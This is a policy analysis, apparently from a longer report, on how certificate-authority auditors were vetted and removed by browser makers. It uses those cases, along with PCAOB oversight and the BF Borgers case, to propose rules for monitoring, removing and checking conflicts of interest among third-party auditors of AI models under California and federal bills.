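In the later cases, the main factor also appears to have been whether an attacker could use the fault immediately. TrustCor and Netlock were small, but browser makers still let their existing certificates run until they expired. Mozilla and Google treated eMudhra both ways within a month. They removed the root above the weak keys entirely, even though 30,000 certificates had to be replaced, and gave G1 a cut-off date.

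Symantec's size delayed its removal from the list but did not prevent it. Chrome eventually rejected Symantec certificates that had not yet expired, so in that respect Symantec's customers fared worse than Entrust's. The cut-off date has since made large removals easier. Google gave Entrust's customers four months' notice before its original cut-off and could let their existing certificates remain valid until they expired.

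No browser maker has had to remove an authority as large as Symantec in an emergency like DigiNotar's. A cut-off date would not protect users from an attacker who already held the authority's keys, so the browser maker would have to choose between leaving users exposed and blocking a large share of the web.

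## The auditors who check certificate authorities

Browser makers rely partly on audits to decide which certificate authorities to trust, so they also have to decide which auditors to trust. Each certificate authority chooses its own auditor and pays the fee. Mozilla normally has no part in hiring the auditor or setting the budget, but it can reject the audit report.

The industry's Baseline Requirements define a qualified auditor. According to Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements*, the auditor must be independent of the certificate authority, have staff who understand both the technology and auditing, and be bound by a law or professional code. It normally needs at least $1 million of liability insurance. It must also hold either WebTrust or ETSI recognition.

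### WebTrust and ETSI

The accountancy profession runs WebTrust. CPA Canada, the national body for Canadian accountants, licenses firms in many countries to audit certificate authorities against the WebTrust criteria. An auditor that finds a serious problem, or can't test everything, can say so in its published opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the authority's controls except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, it concludes that the controls don't work. In a disclaimer, it declines to give an opinion because it has too little evidence.

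ETSI is a European standards organisation. National bodies, such as Germany's DAkkS, accredit the firms that audit against its standards, much as UKAS accredits certifiers of AI management systems. These accreditors mainly serve eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, so an auditor can satisfy its accreditor without giving browser makers everything they want.

An ETSI auditor issues a public attestation only if no critical fault remains, and puts the details in a confidential report to the certificate authority. In 2018, ETSI's committee and an association of auditors defended this arrangement in a joint statement, arguing that publishing weaknesses could put security at risk. Wayne Thayer replied for Mozilla in *Misissuance and BR Audit Statements* (2018) that publishing a fault after its repair would show users what risks they were taking and help other authorities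 improve. He also asked how an auditor could issue an unbroken series of clean attestations if it had found a critical fault in between.

### How Mozilla checks an auditor

For a WebTrust audit, Mozilla's staff look for the auditor's name and country on CPA Canada's public list of licensed practitioners. For an ETSI audit, they look for the firm and its accreditation on the member list of the Accredited Conformity Assessment Bodies' Council (ACAB'c), the association behind the 2018 statement. An ETSI auditor that isn't listed must explain why in writing and document its accreditation, and Mozilla asks the council for an opinion.

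Mozilla also requires the certificate authority to submit the audit team's size, qualifications and average experience, the independence rules the team must follow, and the names of any outside specialists. The authority normally names the lead auditor too. One person can do the whole audit if someone else reviews its quality.

The audit statement has to identify the certificates it covers by their digital fingerprints, so that software can compare them with the shared database. Mozilla (2025) reported that several audits had nevertheless left out certificates they should have covered. The statement should also list every location in scope, whether the auditors visited it in person, and which criteria they checked there. A reader can then see, for instance, that the auditors never entered a certain data centre.

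Until 2020, Mozilla had no regular reminder to recheck auditors. In *Verifying Auditor Qualifications*, Kathleen Wilson (2020) announced a database field that prompts browser makers to confirm each auditor's standing every year. In the discussion, Arvid Vermote pointed out that WebTrust didn't publish a history of its licences, so certificate authorities couldn't tell whether a firm had withdrawn or lost its licence. The Dutch accreditor, by contrast, published its suspensions and withdrawals.

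### The one office that Mozilla refuses

Mozilla's clearest action against an auditor followed the 2016 case of WoSign, which was audited by the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY). Google had told Mozilla about a series of errors at WoSign, including unchecked advertising text inside certificates and validity periods that didn't match WoSign's published rules. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of them. Another batch of wrongly issued certificates never appeared in WoSign's next audit. WoSign argued that the problem was too technical for most auditors to find.

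In October 2016, Kathleen Wilson announced in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* that Mozilla would no longer accept audits by EY Hong Kong. Her colleague Gervase Markham explained that the ban was permanent and covered that office's audits anywhere in the world, but not audits by other EY offices. Mozilla might consider broader action if it found problems with EY's audits elsewhere. If WoSign wanted to return with new roots, it would need a different licensed auditor to confirm that it had fixed its problems.

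Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* still lists only the Hong Kong office as a disqualified auditor, although Mozilla reserves the right to refuse entire firms. Refusing one office spares the many EY clients whose auditors had nothing to do with WoSign. But the ban doesn't apply to the people who did the work if they move to another office or firm.

### Symantec's Korean partner

EY's Korean office audited CrossCert, the partner company behind the wrongly issued Symantec certificates that came to light in 2017. The office had not examined all the intermediate certificates CrossCert could use. It first said that CrossCert hadn't disclosed the full list, but later said that CrossCert had supplied the list and, for budgetary reasons, limited the part to be sampled.

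Symantec (2017) responded to these conflicting accounts by refusing further audits from EY Korea. It also refused audits from EY's Brazilian office, which had given contradictory dates in a letter about another partner and then used outdated criteria. Symantec's decisions didn't bind other certificate authorities. It also gave up little by making them, because it was closing the partner programme anyway.

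Mozilla didn't follow with its own ban. Thayer opened a public case file, *Ernst & Young (Hanyoung) Korea*, to track concerns about the office's audits of CrossCert and the Korean government's certificate system. He closed it without recording any refusal or giving a reason.

### Milder responses to failed audits

Mozilla more often writes a note on the auditor's record in the shared database. In 2018, a user called hg5196 asked Mozilla to stop accepting Deloitte Anjin's audits, in *Distrust the WebTrust Audit of Deloitte Anjin South Korea*. A Korean government authority had issued certificates covering whole public suffixes, the shared endings under which unrelated organisations register domain names, and Deloitte Anjin had still given it a clean report. Mozilla added a note and closed the case.

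Later that year, Thayer noticed that EY's New York office had given clean reports to Comodo, a large certificate authority, despite several failures in the audit period that were documented on Mozilla's public issue tracker. He planned to put a note on EY's record. Comodo then admitted that it hadn't told EY about the failures. Thayer proposed requiring authorities to tell their auditors about such incidents, but he also expected auditors to discover them on their own.

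Ryan Sleevi (2018), in *Questions regarding the qualifications and competency of TUVIT*, suggested rejecting audits by the German ETSI auditor TUVIT and by two named people for at least one year and perhaps three. TUVIT had certified T-Systems, whose qualified certificates (a category with special status under eIDAS) all lacked a required statement. When Sleevi complained, TUVIT classed the fault as minor and gave T-Systems three months to correct it. One of the two people Sleevi named handled the complaint, although he was also listed as the lead auditor. TUVIT does not appear on Mozilla's list of disqualified auditors.

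Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Mistakes* puts most of the immediate burden of a bad audit on the certificate authority. If its auditor overlooked an egregious fault, the authority must correct the fault and have a new audit. It can switch auditors, or keep the same one if that auditor produces a correction plan and then carries out a partial audit. Either way, the original auditor must document how it will avoid the same mistakes. That auditor's standing with Mozilla is at risk only if it can't show that it has fixed its methods.

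Anyone can open a public case against an auditor, but the auditor doesn't have to reply. Mozilla requires certificate authorities to respond to cases against them, but has no separate policy for auditors. It acknowledges that some audit firms tightly control what their employees may say in public.

### The debate over the auditors' council

In 2020, Kathleen Wilson considered using the member list of ACAB'c, a council of European auditors, as a shortcut for checking ETSI auditors. Sleevi thought this was premature because he had seen little evidence of how the council supervised its members. Vermote argued that the council represented only a few of Europe's auditors and that national accreditors were the accurate source. Wilson kept the list only as a preliminary check.

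Ben Wilson (2021) went further that December in *Policy 2.8* and proposed requiring every ETSI auditor to join the council. He argued that membership was free and that the council had made reports more consistent by giving auditors guidance and a template that met Mozilla's needs. Sleevi now supported him. National accreditors worked for European regulators, whereas the council had at least offered to meet browser makers' needs.

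Tim Hollebeek of the certificate authority DigiCert objected to making auditors join the council, a small, voluntary association of mostly French and German firms. He argued that Mozilla should instead write down what it wanted from auditors, and could require the template directly. He warned that the council might later charge fees or adopt rules that some auditors couldn't meet, and that government auditors might find membership awkward. He also expected firms that joined only to satisfy Mozilla to ignore the council afterwards. Sleevi replied that Mozilla already relied on WebTrust, which charged for its licences and restricted who could hold one.

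Hollebeek was right that requiring the template would improve the reports without making membership compulsory. But a template can't show whether an auditor did the work well, and neither side produced evidence that council members missed fewer faults than other ETSI auditors.

Mozilla's draft changed from "should" to "must" and back again. Kathleen Wilson explained in April 2022 that Mozilla had hesitated because it had learned during the previous year that an auditor could drop off a recognised list for business reasons unrelated to its work, even after finishing an audit. By the end of the discussion, she supported Sleevi's compromise, under which ETSI auditors must belong to the council and WebTrust auditors must be enrolled with CPA Canada, but Mozilla may temporarily waive either requirement. With a waiver, a certificate authority that hired its auditor in good faith would not have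 to repeat the audit because of someone else's commercial dispute.

### What the audits caught and missed

People other than auditors raised the alarm in the main failures. Members of the public or independent researchers exposed the failures at DigiNotar, CrossCert, TrustCor and eMudhra. Another outsider, Ian Carroll, described a breach at the certificate authority E-Tuğra in a blog post. Browser makers helped expose the failures at WoSign, and Google (2015) found unauthorised test certificates that Symantec's own investigation had missed.

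Auditors have also found less dramatic faults. Thayer, who worked at the certificate authority GoDaddy before he joined Mozilla, gave an example in *Concerns regarding Mozilla Root Program/Baseline Requirements* (2013). GoDaddy's auditors discovered that it had renewed some certificates for up to 63 months, when the limit was 60. About a quarter of the compliance cases in Mozilla's March 2026 update were also audit findings. Audits may also prompt authorities to correct faults quietly beforehand, but nobody has measured this benefit.

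The usual defence of auditors is that they test controls on a sample and can't inspect everything. EY Korea sampled 25 certificates for one CrossCert audit. If one certificate in 100 is faulty, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing no faulty ones. The auditor would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Audits can also miss faults that fall outside the period they cover. Symantec defended the CrossCert audits by pointing out that all 127 wrongly issued certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, while the most recent audit covered July 2015 to June 2016. Even a check of every certificate from that year would have missed them.

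Mozilla accepts sampling as an excuse for missing many faults in websites' certificates, but not for missing faults such as invalid keys in root and intermediate certificates, which are far fewer and far more powerful. Sampling doesn't excuse the T-Systems case either, because every relevant certificate had the same fault and any sample would have contained it. TUVIT's auditors had checked the certificates by eye and missed it. Sampling also doesn't easily explain why two rounds of audits missed eMudhra's eight weak intermediate certificates, although their keys may have looked normal to anyone who didn't test whether they could be guessed.

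CrossCert's audit had a more basic problem, because CrossCert itself had helped narrow what the auditor examined. Symantec relied on such audits as its main check on partners' work, but didn't notice the gap until 2017. Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, also failed to notice that some required partner audits were missing.

Some of the audits found serious faults, but Symantec and Mozilla did little about them. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes a damning report in which Deloitte found that Certsuperior, another Symantec partner, had an insecure network and allowed untrusted staff to issue certificates. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the faults, but it didn't tell Mozilla or check the certificates already issued. Symantec's own audits for 2015 reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla didn't object when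 it received those reports, so when it investigated Symantec in 2017, it decided that it couldn't reasonably punish the company for those findings.

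## Monitoring AI auditors and removing them after failures

Mozilla's list of disqualified auditors still contains only one office, although other firms also missed obvious faults. Operators of AI trust lists will likewise have to decide how bad an audit must be before they remove the auditor.

### What counts as a failure

An auditor failure is a conclusion that misleads the people relying on it, or conduct that gives them good reason to doubt the auditor's other conclusions. An auditor can fail without being at fault. Northgate, the hypothetical 25-person firm, could fail in four ways:

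| Failure | Example | Best evidence | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest miss | Northgate runs the accepted tests properly but overlooks a model's hacking skill | Competent auditors with the same access and methods overlook it too | Correct the report, improve the method, stay listed |
| Negligence | Northgate skips a test that its own procedure requires | Working papers compared with the procedure | Repairs and closer inspection; suspension or removal if serious or repeated |
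| Misrepresentation | Northgate reports tests it never ran | Test logs, computing bills, staff testimony | Removal |
| Lost independence | Northgate lets the developer rewrite its findings | Contracts, drafts, messages, ownership records | Stop the affected work; removal if Northgate hid the problem or can't end it |

Northgate shouldn't lose its listing for one honest miss, because removal would punish it for limits that every other auditor shares. But if rivals with the same access repeatedly find problems that Northgate overlooks, it lacks the competence that its listing implies, and the list keeper should narrow its scope or remove it, even if its staff worked hard.

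An auditor should lose its listing for misrepresentation, even if the model it audited turns out to be safe. The list keeper sees few of the tests itself and takes the auditor's word for the rest, so one invented result casts doubt on all of that auditor's other reports.

The hardest distinction to draw is between an honest miss and negligence, because warning signs look more obvious after an incident than before it. A list keeper could guard against hindsight by giving a second auditor the same model version, access and amount of time, without revealing what went wrong. If the second auditor also misses the fault, negligence is harder to argue. This works only if the developer has kept that version, and California's record-keeping rule for auditors requires them to keep documents but not models.

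Negligence is also hard to prove without an agreed standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards companies must meet (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Until there is an agreed standard, the firmest basis for judging an auditor is its own written procedure, since a firm has little excuse for skipping a test it promised to run.

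### How a list keeper would find out

California's AB 1405 relies mainly on misconduct reports to monitor AI auditors. By 1 January 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open an online channel where anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, the agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement. The law doesn't require the agency to publish the reports, so a hospital group choosing an auditor may not learn about complaints against it.

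Few outsiders will have much to report, because the auditee can keep the audit report private and has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. The auditor's own staff are therefore the most likely source of good evidence. AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from retaliating against employees who report to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from preventing such reports through contracts or other means. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law.

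This protection covers "an employee", so a freelance tester hired for one project may fall outside it. It also doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist or warns the auditee's customers. In a firm of 25 people, management could often guess who made a confidential report.

The ten-year record-keeping rule lets an investigator examine an old audit after a new incident. However, AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. The agency has express power to investigate only after someone reports a violation, so a well-paid team that produced lenient audits and kept quiet could remain registered for years.

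SB 813 also requires yearly reports from the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that the agency designates. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation, and an IVO that redacts part of a report must keep the full version for five years. These reports could reveal a new funder with an interest in the results. But they don't have to cover the quality of finished audits, and an IVO that skips tests is unlikely to say so in its own summary.

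#### Checks under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further. It would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an extra assessment at any time, even without a complaint, to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but it sets no minimum number of these checks. The Under Secretary could also demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, which the IVO and developer would have to keep for at least five years.

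IVOs would report their sources of funding and audit their own leadership and staff for independence. If an IVO determined from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk would be 72 hours.

The duty to correct a finding is useful because a model can change after an audit, and researchers can discover new ways to misuse it. But the deadline is counted from when the IVO itself decides the finding is invalid, so an IVO could delay by continuing to study the problem. A list keeper could check for this by asking when the IVO's staff first saw the new evidence.

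### The grounds and procedures for removal

No official list keeper appears to have removed an AI auditor yet, so the rules below are untested. California is still preparing its lists, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Singapore accredited its first five testers only in October 2026.

#### California

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write procedures for suspending an IVO's designation or ending it. The final text on GovBuddy requires those procedures to consider:

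- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The fifth ground, the broadest, would let the agency act on a pattern of evasive answers without proving that any particular audit was wrong, much as browser makers act when they lose confidence in a certificate authority. The last ground reflects the damage an auditor could do by losing a developer's confidential files or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

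None of the six grounds leads automatically to removal. The agency will have to decide how serious a breach must be, how long a suspension can last, and whether the IVO gets a hearing. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, applied five similar grounds to every registered auditor. The final version applies its grounds only to IVOs and adds cybersecurity and false statements in applications.

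Under AB 1405, any violation is a ground for removal from the register and for referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Violations range from omitting a registration number from an advertisement to inventing test results, so the agency will have to use judgement. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity "to cure or contest the removal".

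A chance to cure makes sense for a late register update but much less sense for a false report, because running the missing tests afterwards doesn't make the auditor honest. The agency could write rules that distinguish the two. Those rules should also cover removed auditors who want to return, since the statute sets no waiting period and doesn't stop a removed firm's owners from registering a new company.

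When the agency refers an accountant to the California Board of Accountancy, the board investigates and reports back. This avoids two investigations under different procedures, and the board has experience investigating professional misconduct. But the board may know little about testing AI models, and the statute is unclear on whether the agency could remove the accountant from its register in the meantime. Two auditors who made the same mistake could also face different investigators and penalties if only one of them is an accountant.

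#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave the Under Secretary less choice. The licensing rules would have to require revocation if the official found that:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO had departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work
- a material change had compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk
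- advances in technology had made its methods obsolete
- it had failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's section on verification.

Panels of experts could advise on revocation, as they could on licensing.

The only exception to the fourth finding is that the IVO would keep its licence if it had identified the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy. There is no exception for a careful IVO that missed a danger nobody knew how to detect. Fathom defends this approach by arguing that the government should be able to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

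Judging auditors by results gives them a reason to improve their methods instead of following a checklist. But serious incidents are rare and depend partly on luck, so a careless IVO could go years without one, and a careful IVO could still lose its licence over a single model. The exception would also reward IVOs for listing every conceivable weakness, because a long list of recommendations would protect them later. Developers might then struggle to see which problems were urgent.

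The bill's test weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its risks, so an incident wouldn't by itself prove that mitigation had been unacceptable. The Under Secretary could use that test to spare an IVO whose judgement was reasonable at the time. Writing an exception for honest mistakes into the bill would be clearer.

A developer's yearly compliance auditor would not hold a licence that the Under Secretary could revoke for poor work. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite could change any of these terms. According to Keith, two of the three speakers on the 1 December panel doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

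#### The EU and the accreditors

Article 36 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on an auditor's past work. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a notified body (an official auditor of high-risk systems) no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body has ten days to tell the affected developers. The authority also reviews the certificates the body has issued and orders the body to suspend or withdraw any it shouldn't have issued.

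After a withdrawal, sound certificates can stay valid for nine months on two conditions. The authority in the developer's country must confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take immediate responsibility for the system and finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The national authority can extend the certificates three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. If a national authority fails to act against a poor notified body, the European Commission can eventually act itself.

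Accreditors can also suspend or withdraw an auditor's accreditation, or reduce its scope. If an accreditor withdrew Northgate's accreditation for AI management systems, the International Accreditation Forum's transfer rules would give clients six months to move to another accredited certifier, or less if their certificates expired sooner. Singapore's testers are accredited for only 12 months, so the AI Verify Foundation can decline to renew a weak tester's accreditation without having to prove misconduct.

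### How the PCAOB inspects financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms regularly, without waiting for complaints. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 US-listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those with a higher risk of error, then read the working papers and question the staff. They also examine how the firm trains its staff and checks its own work.

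The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't corrected them by then. This encourages firms to fix their controls, but clients may hire a firm in the meantime without knowing that its controls are weak.

In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate at the four largest US firms was 20%. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because the inspectors look for risky ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, an organization that keeps a list of AI auditors and inspects them as thoroughly should expect to find many faults, and it would soon empty the list if it removed an auditor for each one.

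For more serious failures, the PCAOB can censure or fine a firm, require it to improve, bar individuals, or revoke its registration, which stops it from auditing US-listed companies. The PCAOB usually chooses milder sanctions for large firms. In April 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million after hundreds of staff had cheated in training exams and the firm had given investigators false information. The firm kept its registration. Revoking it would have disrupted many clients who had done nothing wrong, but false statements to an inspector are among the strongest grounds for removal.

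The process can be slow. PCAOB disciplinary cases normally stay confidential until they end. Firms can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB, and an appeal normally puts the sanction on hold. This protects innocent firms from losing clients over an accusation, but guilty firms can meanwhile keep signing audits.

The PCAOB has also come under political pressure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision on procedural grounds. The PCAOB's chair left that July at the SEC chairman's request. The board's 2026 budget was about $362 million, roughly 9% less than in 2025. AI auditors overseen by a similar body would have reason to watch whether it had the money and political backing to inspect them.

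### The BF Borgers case

On 3 May 2024, the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from auditing for companies that report to it. The SEC found that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least three quarters of its 369 clients in that period filed accounts that relied on its deficient work.

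Staff at BF Borgers copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody had carried out. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers himself $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

The PCAOB normally conducts annual inspections of firms with that many clients, yet the false paperwork continued for about two and a half years. An inspector who checks only whether the required documents exist could easily accept forged ones. The keeper of a list of AI auditors should therefore compare an auditor's reports with records that are harder to fake, such as the developer's own logs of when the auditor used the model and how many tests it ran.

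#### What happened to the clients

The bar took effect immediately. Companies could no longer include BF Borgers' audit reports in new SEC filings, even if the firm had signed them years earlier, and needed a new auditor to re-audit any year they still had to report. A small company's annual report normally includes two years of audited accounts, so its next report would require a repeat of the 2023 audit as well as the 2024 audit.

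The order didn't automatically invalidate annual reports already on file. SEC staff said companies didn't necessarily have to amend them because of the order alone, but should consider whether they needed correcting. This spared hundreds of companies from having to replace all their past filings at once, but it also left investors relying on accounts that nobody had properly audited.

Many clients had to file quarterly reports by 15 May, 12 days after the order, and could get only five extra days. A new auditor had to review each report first. Trump Media, the best-known client, hired a replacement within days and filed on 20 May. Other companies missed the deadline, and the Nasdaq stock exchange warned them that they no longer met its rules.

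The SEC had good reason to act at once against BF Borgers, which forged its records. But much of the burden fell on the firm's clients, including those that did not know what it was doing. Finding a new financial auditor in 12 days is difficult even though the US has hundreds of them, and AI developers would have far fewer auditors to choose from.

### How much removal must cost to deter leniency

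Suppose Northgate could earn an extra $2 million by passing a model it should have failed, perhaps because the grateful developer would give it more work. If the list keeper has a 5% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is 5% of whatever Northgate would lose by removal. A purely self-interested firm is deterred only if:

0.05 × loss > $2 million, so loss > $40 million.

Few small auditors have a listing worth that much. If Northgate's listing would bring in $1 million of profit a year for the next ten years, removal costs it at most $10 million. The expected penalty is then $500,000, a quarter of what it gains.

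More inspections raise the chance of exposing a lenient audit. If each inspection has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of *n* inspections does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Inspections of the same audit | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $40 million |
| 3 | 14% | $14 million |
| 5 | 23% | $8.8 million |
| 10 | 40% | $5 million |

Ten inspections soon after the audit would raise Northgate's expected penalty to about $4 million, enough to deter it. If the list keeper instead inspected once at the end of each year for ten years, the expected penalty would be just under $2 million, because Northgate would already have collected years of profit by the time a late inspection caught it.

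Keeping records for ten years deters misconduct only if inspectors also use them to re-examine old audits. If Northgate were lenient every year and each yearly inspection covered only its newest audit, each lenient audit would face the 5% risk only once, and the threshold would remain $40 million.

The inspections also have to be independent, because ten inspectors who use the same inadequate test will probably all miss the same fault. For AI audits, a better inspection may help more than several extra ones. Raising the chance of detection in a single inspection from 5% to 20% would cut the necessary loss from $40 million to $10 million.

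Harsher penalties for removed auditors would also help, such as recovering the fee, fining the firm or barring its leaders from other listed auditors. Raising a fine above what a firm can pay doesn't deter it further, so fines have a limited effect on small auditors. Without a bar on its leaders, they could close Northgate and start again under another name.

Heavy penalties also fall on honest auditors if the list keeper makes mistakes. If an audit carries a 2% chance of losing a $40 million listing over a fault that nobody could have found, the auditor's expected cost is $800,000. It would have to charge for that risk or refuse to audit the most dangerous models, which need outside scrutiny most. This is the strongest practical reason to protect auditors from penalties for honest misses.

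### A hard case: the model that passed

Suppose Northgate, an officially listed auditor, reports that a developer has adequate safeguards against the use of its model in cyberattacks. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals' networks, and patients die. The press calls for Northgate's removal from the list that evening.

#### Interim suspension

The list keeper should first order Northgate and the developer to preserve their records, including the version of the model that Northgate tested. It should then find out what Northgate concluded. If Northgate warned that it had no access to the version the criminals used, the developer may be responsible for the failure.

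The incident alone doesn't justify suspending Northgate from all work. Suspending it only from cyber assessments would be reasonable if it was using the same doubtful method on other models. The list keeper should suspend the whole firm if it finds signs of invented results, or if Northgate refuses to hand over its papers.

AB 1405 requires notice and a chance to respond before removal but does not mention interim suspension, so the agency would probably have to provide for it in regulations. SB 813 already calls for suspension procedures for IVOs. The federal Administrative Procedure Act normally requires notice and a chance to comply before an agency suspends a licence, with exceptions for wilful misconduct and public safety.

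An interim suspension needs a time limit because clients may leave Northgate even if it is eventually cleared. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders against dangerous AI models are a possible template. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could seek a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill has no similar procedure for suspending auditors.

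#### Earlier reports and re-audits

Northgate has assessed 11 other models. The list keeper should tell relying parties which reports are in doubt, but under AB 1405 it may not have a list of those reports, because auditors don't have to file them with the agency. An insurer might not know that three of its customers relied on Northgate. A public index of each auditor's reports would solve this without revealing confidential contents.

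What happens to those reports should depend on why Northgate failed:

- After an honest miss, the list keeper can leave them in force, tell readers about the newly discovered weakness, and have auditors test for it in the models most exposed to it.
- After negligence by one team, it should order re-audits of that team's work and check a sample of the rest.
- After misrepresentation, it should stop accepting all of Northgate's reports as evidence of safety until another auditor has checked them.

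Re-audit deadlines should be shorter for more dangerous systems. The list keeper might allow 30 days for a widely used model with advanced hacking capabilities, and postpone a low-risk system's re-audit until its next scheduled audit. The EU's 12 months is more realistic for a full assessment than the 12 days that BF Borgers' clients had, but it is too long to leave a dangerous model unchecked. The developer could restrict risky features until the re-audit is finished. Deadlines would also have to account for how few other auditors could do the work.

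#### Appeal

Northgate should be able to have its appeal heard by people who took no part in the investigation and have no ties to the developer or to rival auditors. They would need access to the confidential evidence and should publish their reasons. A suspension based on current danger should continue during the appeal, although most PCAOB sanctions are paused during appeals. A permanent removal could wait for the result, as long as Northgate did no work in the disputed area in the meantime.

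If the investigation finds that Northgate ran every test in its procedure, and two other auditors also pass the old model without being told about the attack, Northgate should keep its listing but change its method. If investigators find from its logs that it ran only 40 of the 200 tests it reported, it should lose the listing, even if the other 160 would also have missed the danger.

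## What counts as a conflict of interest for an AI auditor

A conflict of interest is an interest or relationship that one could reasonably expect to bias an auditor's judgement, whether or not it does. If an auditor such as Northgate gets 60% of its revenue from one developer, it has a conflict even in a year when it fails that developer's model.

This definition concerns the auditor's circumstances rather than its state of mind, because a list keeper can read a contract before an audit begins but can rarely tell why an auditor chose a mild word over a harsh one. An auditor can meet the definition without having done anything wrong. MIT (2025) likewise tells its researchers that a conflict, or the appearance of one, does not imply wrongdoing. Researchers must eliminate some conflicts but can manage others if they disclose them fully and promptly. A critic who finds that Northgate had a conflict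 therefore has good reason to check its report but hasn't shown that the report is wrong.

### The forms a conflict can take

**Fees from the auditee.** Northgate has a reason to please a developer that pays it, and that reason grows with the developer's share of Northgate's revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

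An auditor has a conflict of interest when its fee depends on the result. A bonus for a passing grade gives the auditor a financial reason to award one. A fixed fee can have a similar effect if both sides expect the next contract to depend on a pass.

**Other services.** If Northgate also sells consulting to the developer for five times the audit fee, it may audit leniently to keep the consulting work.

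An auditor has a conflict of interest when it **reviews its own work**. If Northgate designed the developer's monitoring system, auditing it honestly might require Northgate to report that its own design is bad. Northgate would have this conflict even if it expected no further business.

**Equity.** An auditor who owns shares in the developer loses money if an unfavorable report lowers the share price. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI hold such shares. Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly.

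**Past or hoped-for employment.** A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or may have helped make the decisions under review. Some have also signed promises not to criticise the company. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, signed one when she left OpenAI, though she later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. She also sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. A tester who hopes to join the developer has a reason to be agreeable, especially since AI companies can offer very high pay.

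**Free computing credits.** Testing a model can require a lot of computing, and the developer can give the auditor free credits for it. These credits save the auditor money, even though it can't use them to pay salaries.

**Dependence on continued access.** Only the developer can let an auditor use its unreleased models, read its internal records and interview its staff. An auditor may soften its findings so the developer will invite it back.

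One contract can create several of these conflicts. Faculty, the Accenture business that will test Anthropic's safeguards, will receive both its fee and its access from Anthropic.

### California's rules

AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from carrying out a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself. The enacted text on CalMatters also prohibits three things:

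- auditing anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee
- seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee while working on the audit
- assigning someone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit.

The ban on job talks ends with the audit, so an auditor could try to impress the developer during the audit and ask for a job as soon as it is over. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature removed that rule. The remaining 12-month waiting period applies to a developer's former employees only if they worked on the subject of the audit, so someone from an unrelated team can leave the developer and start auditing it immediately.

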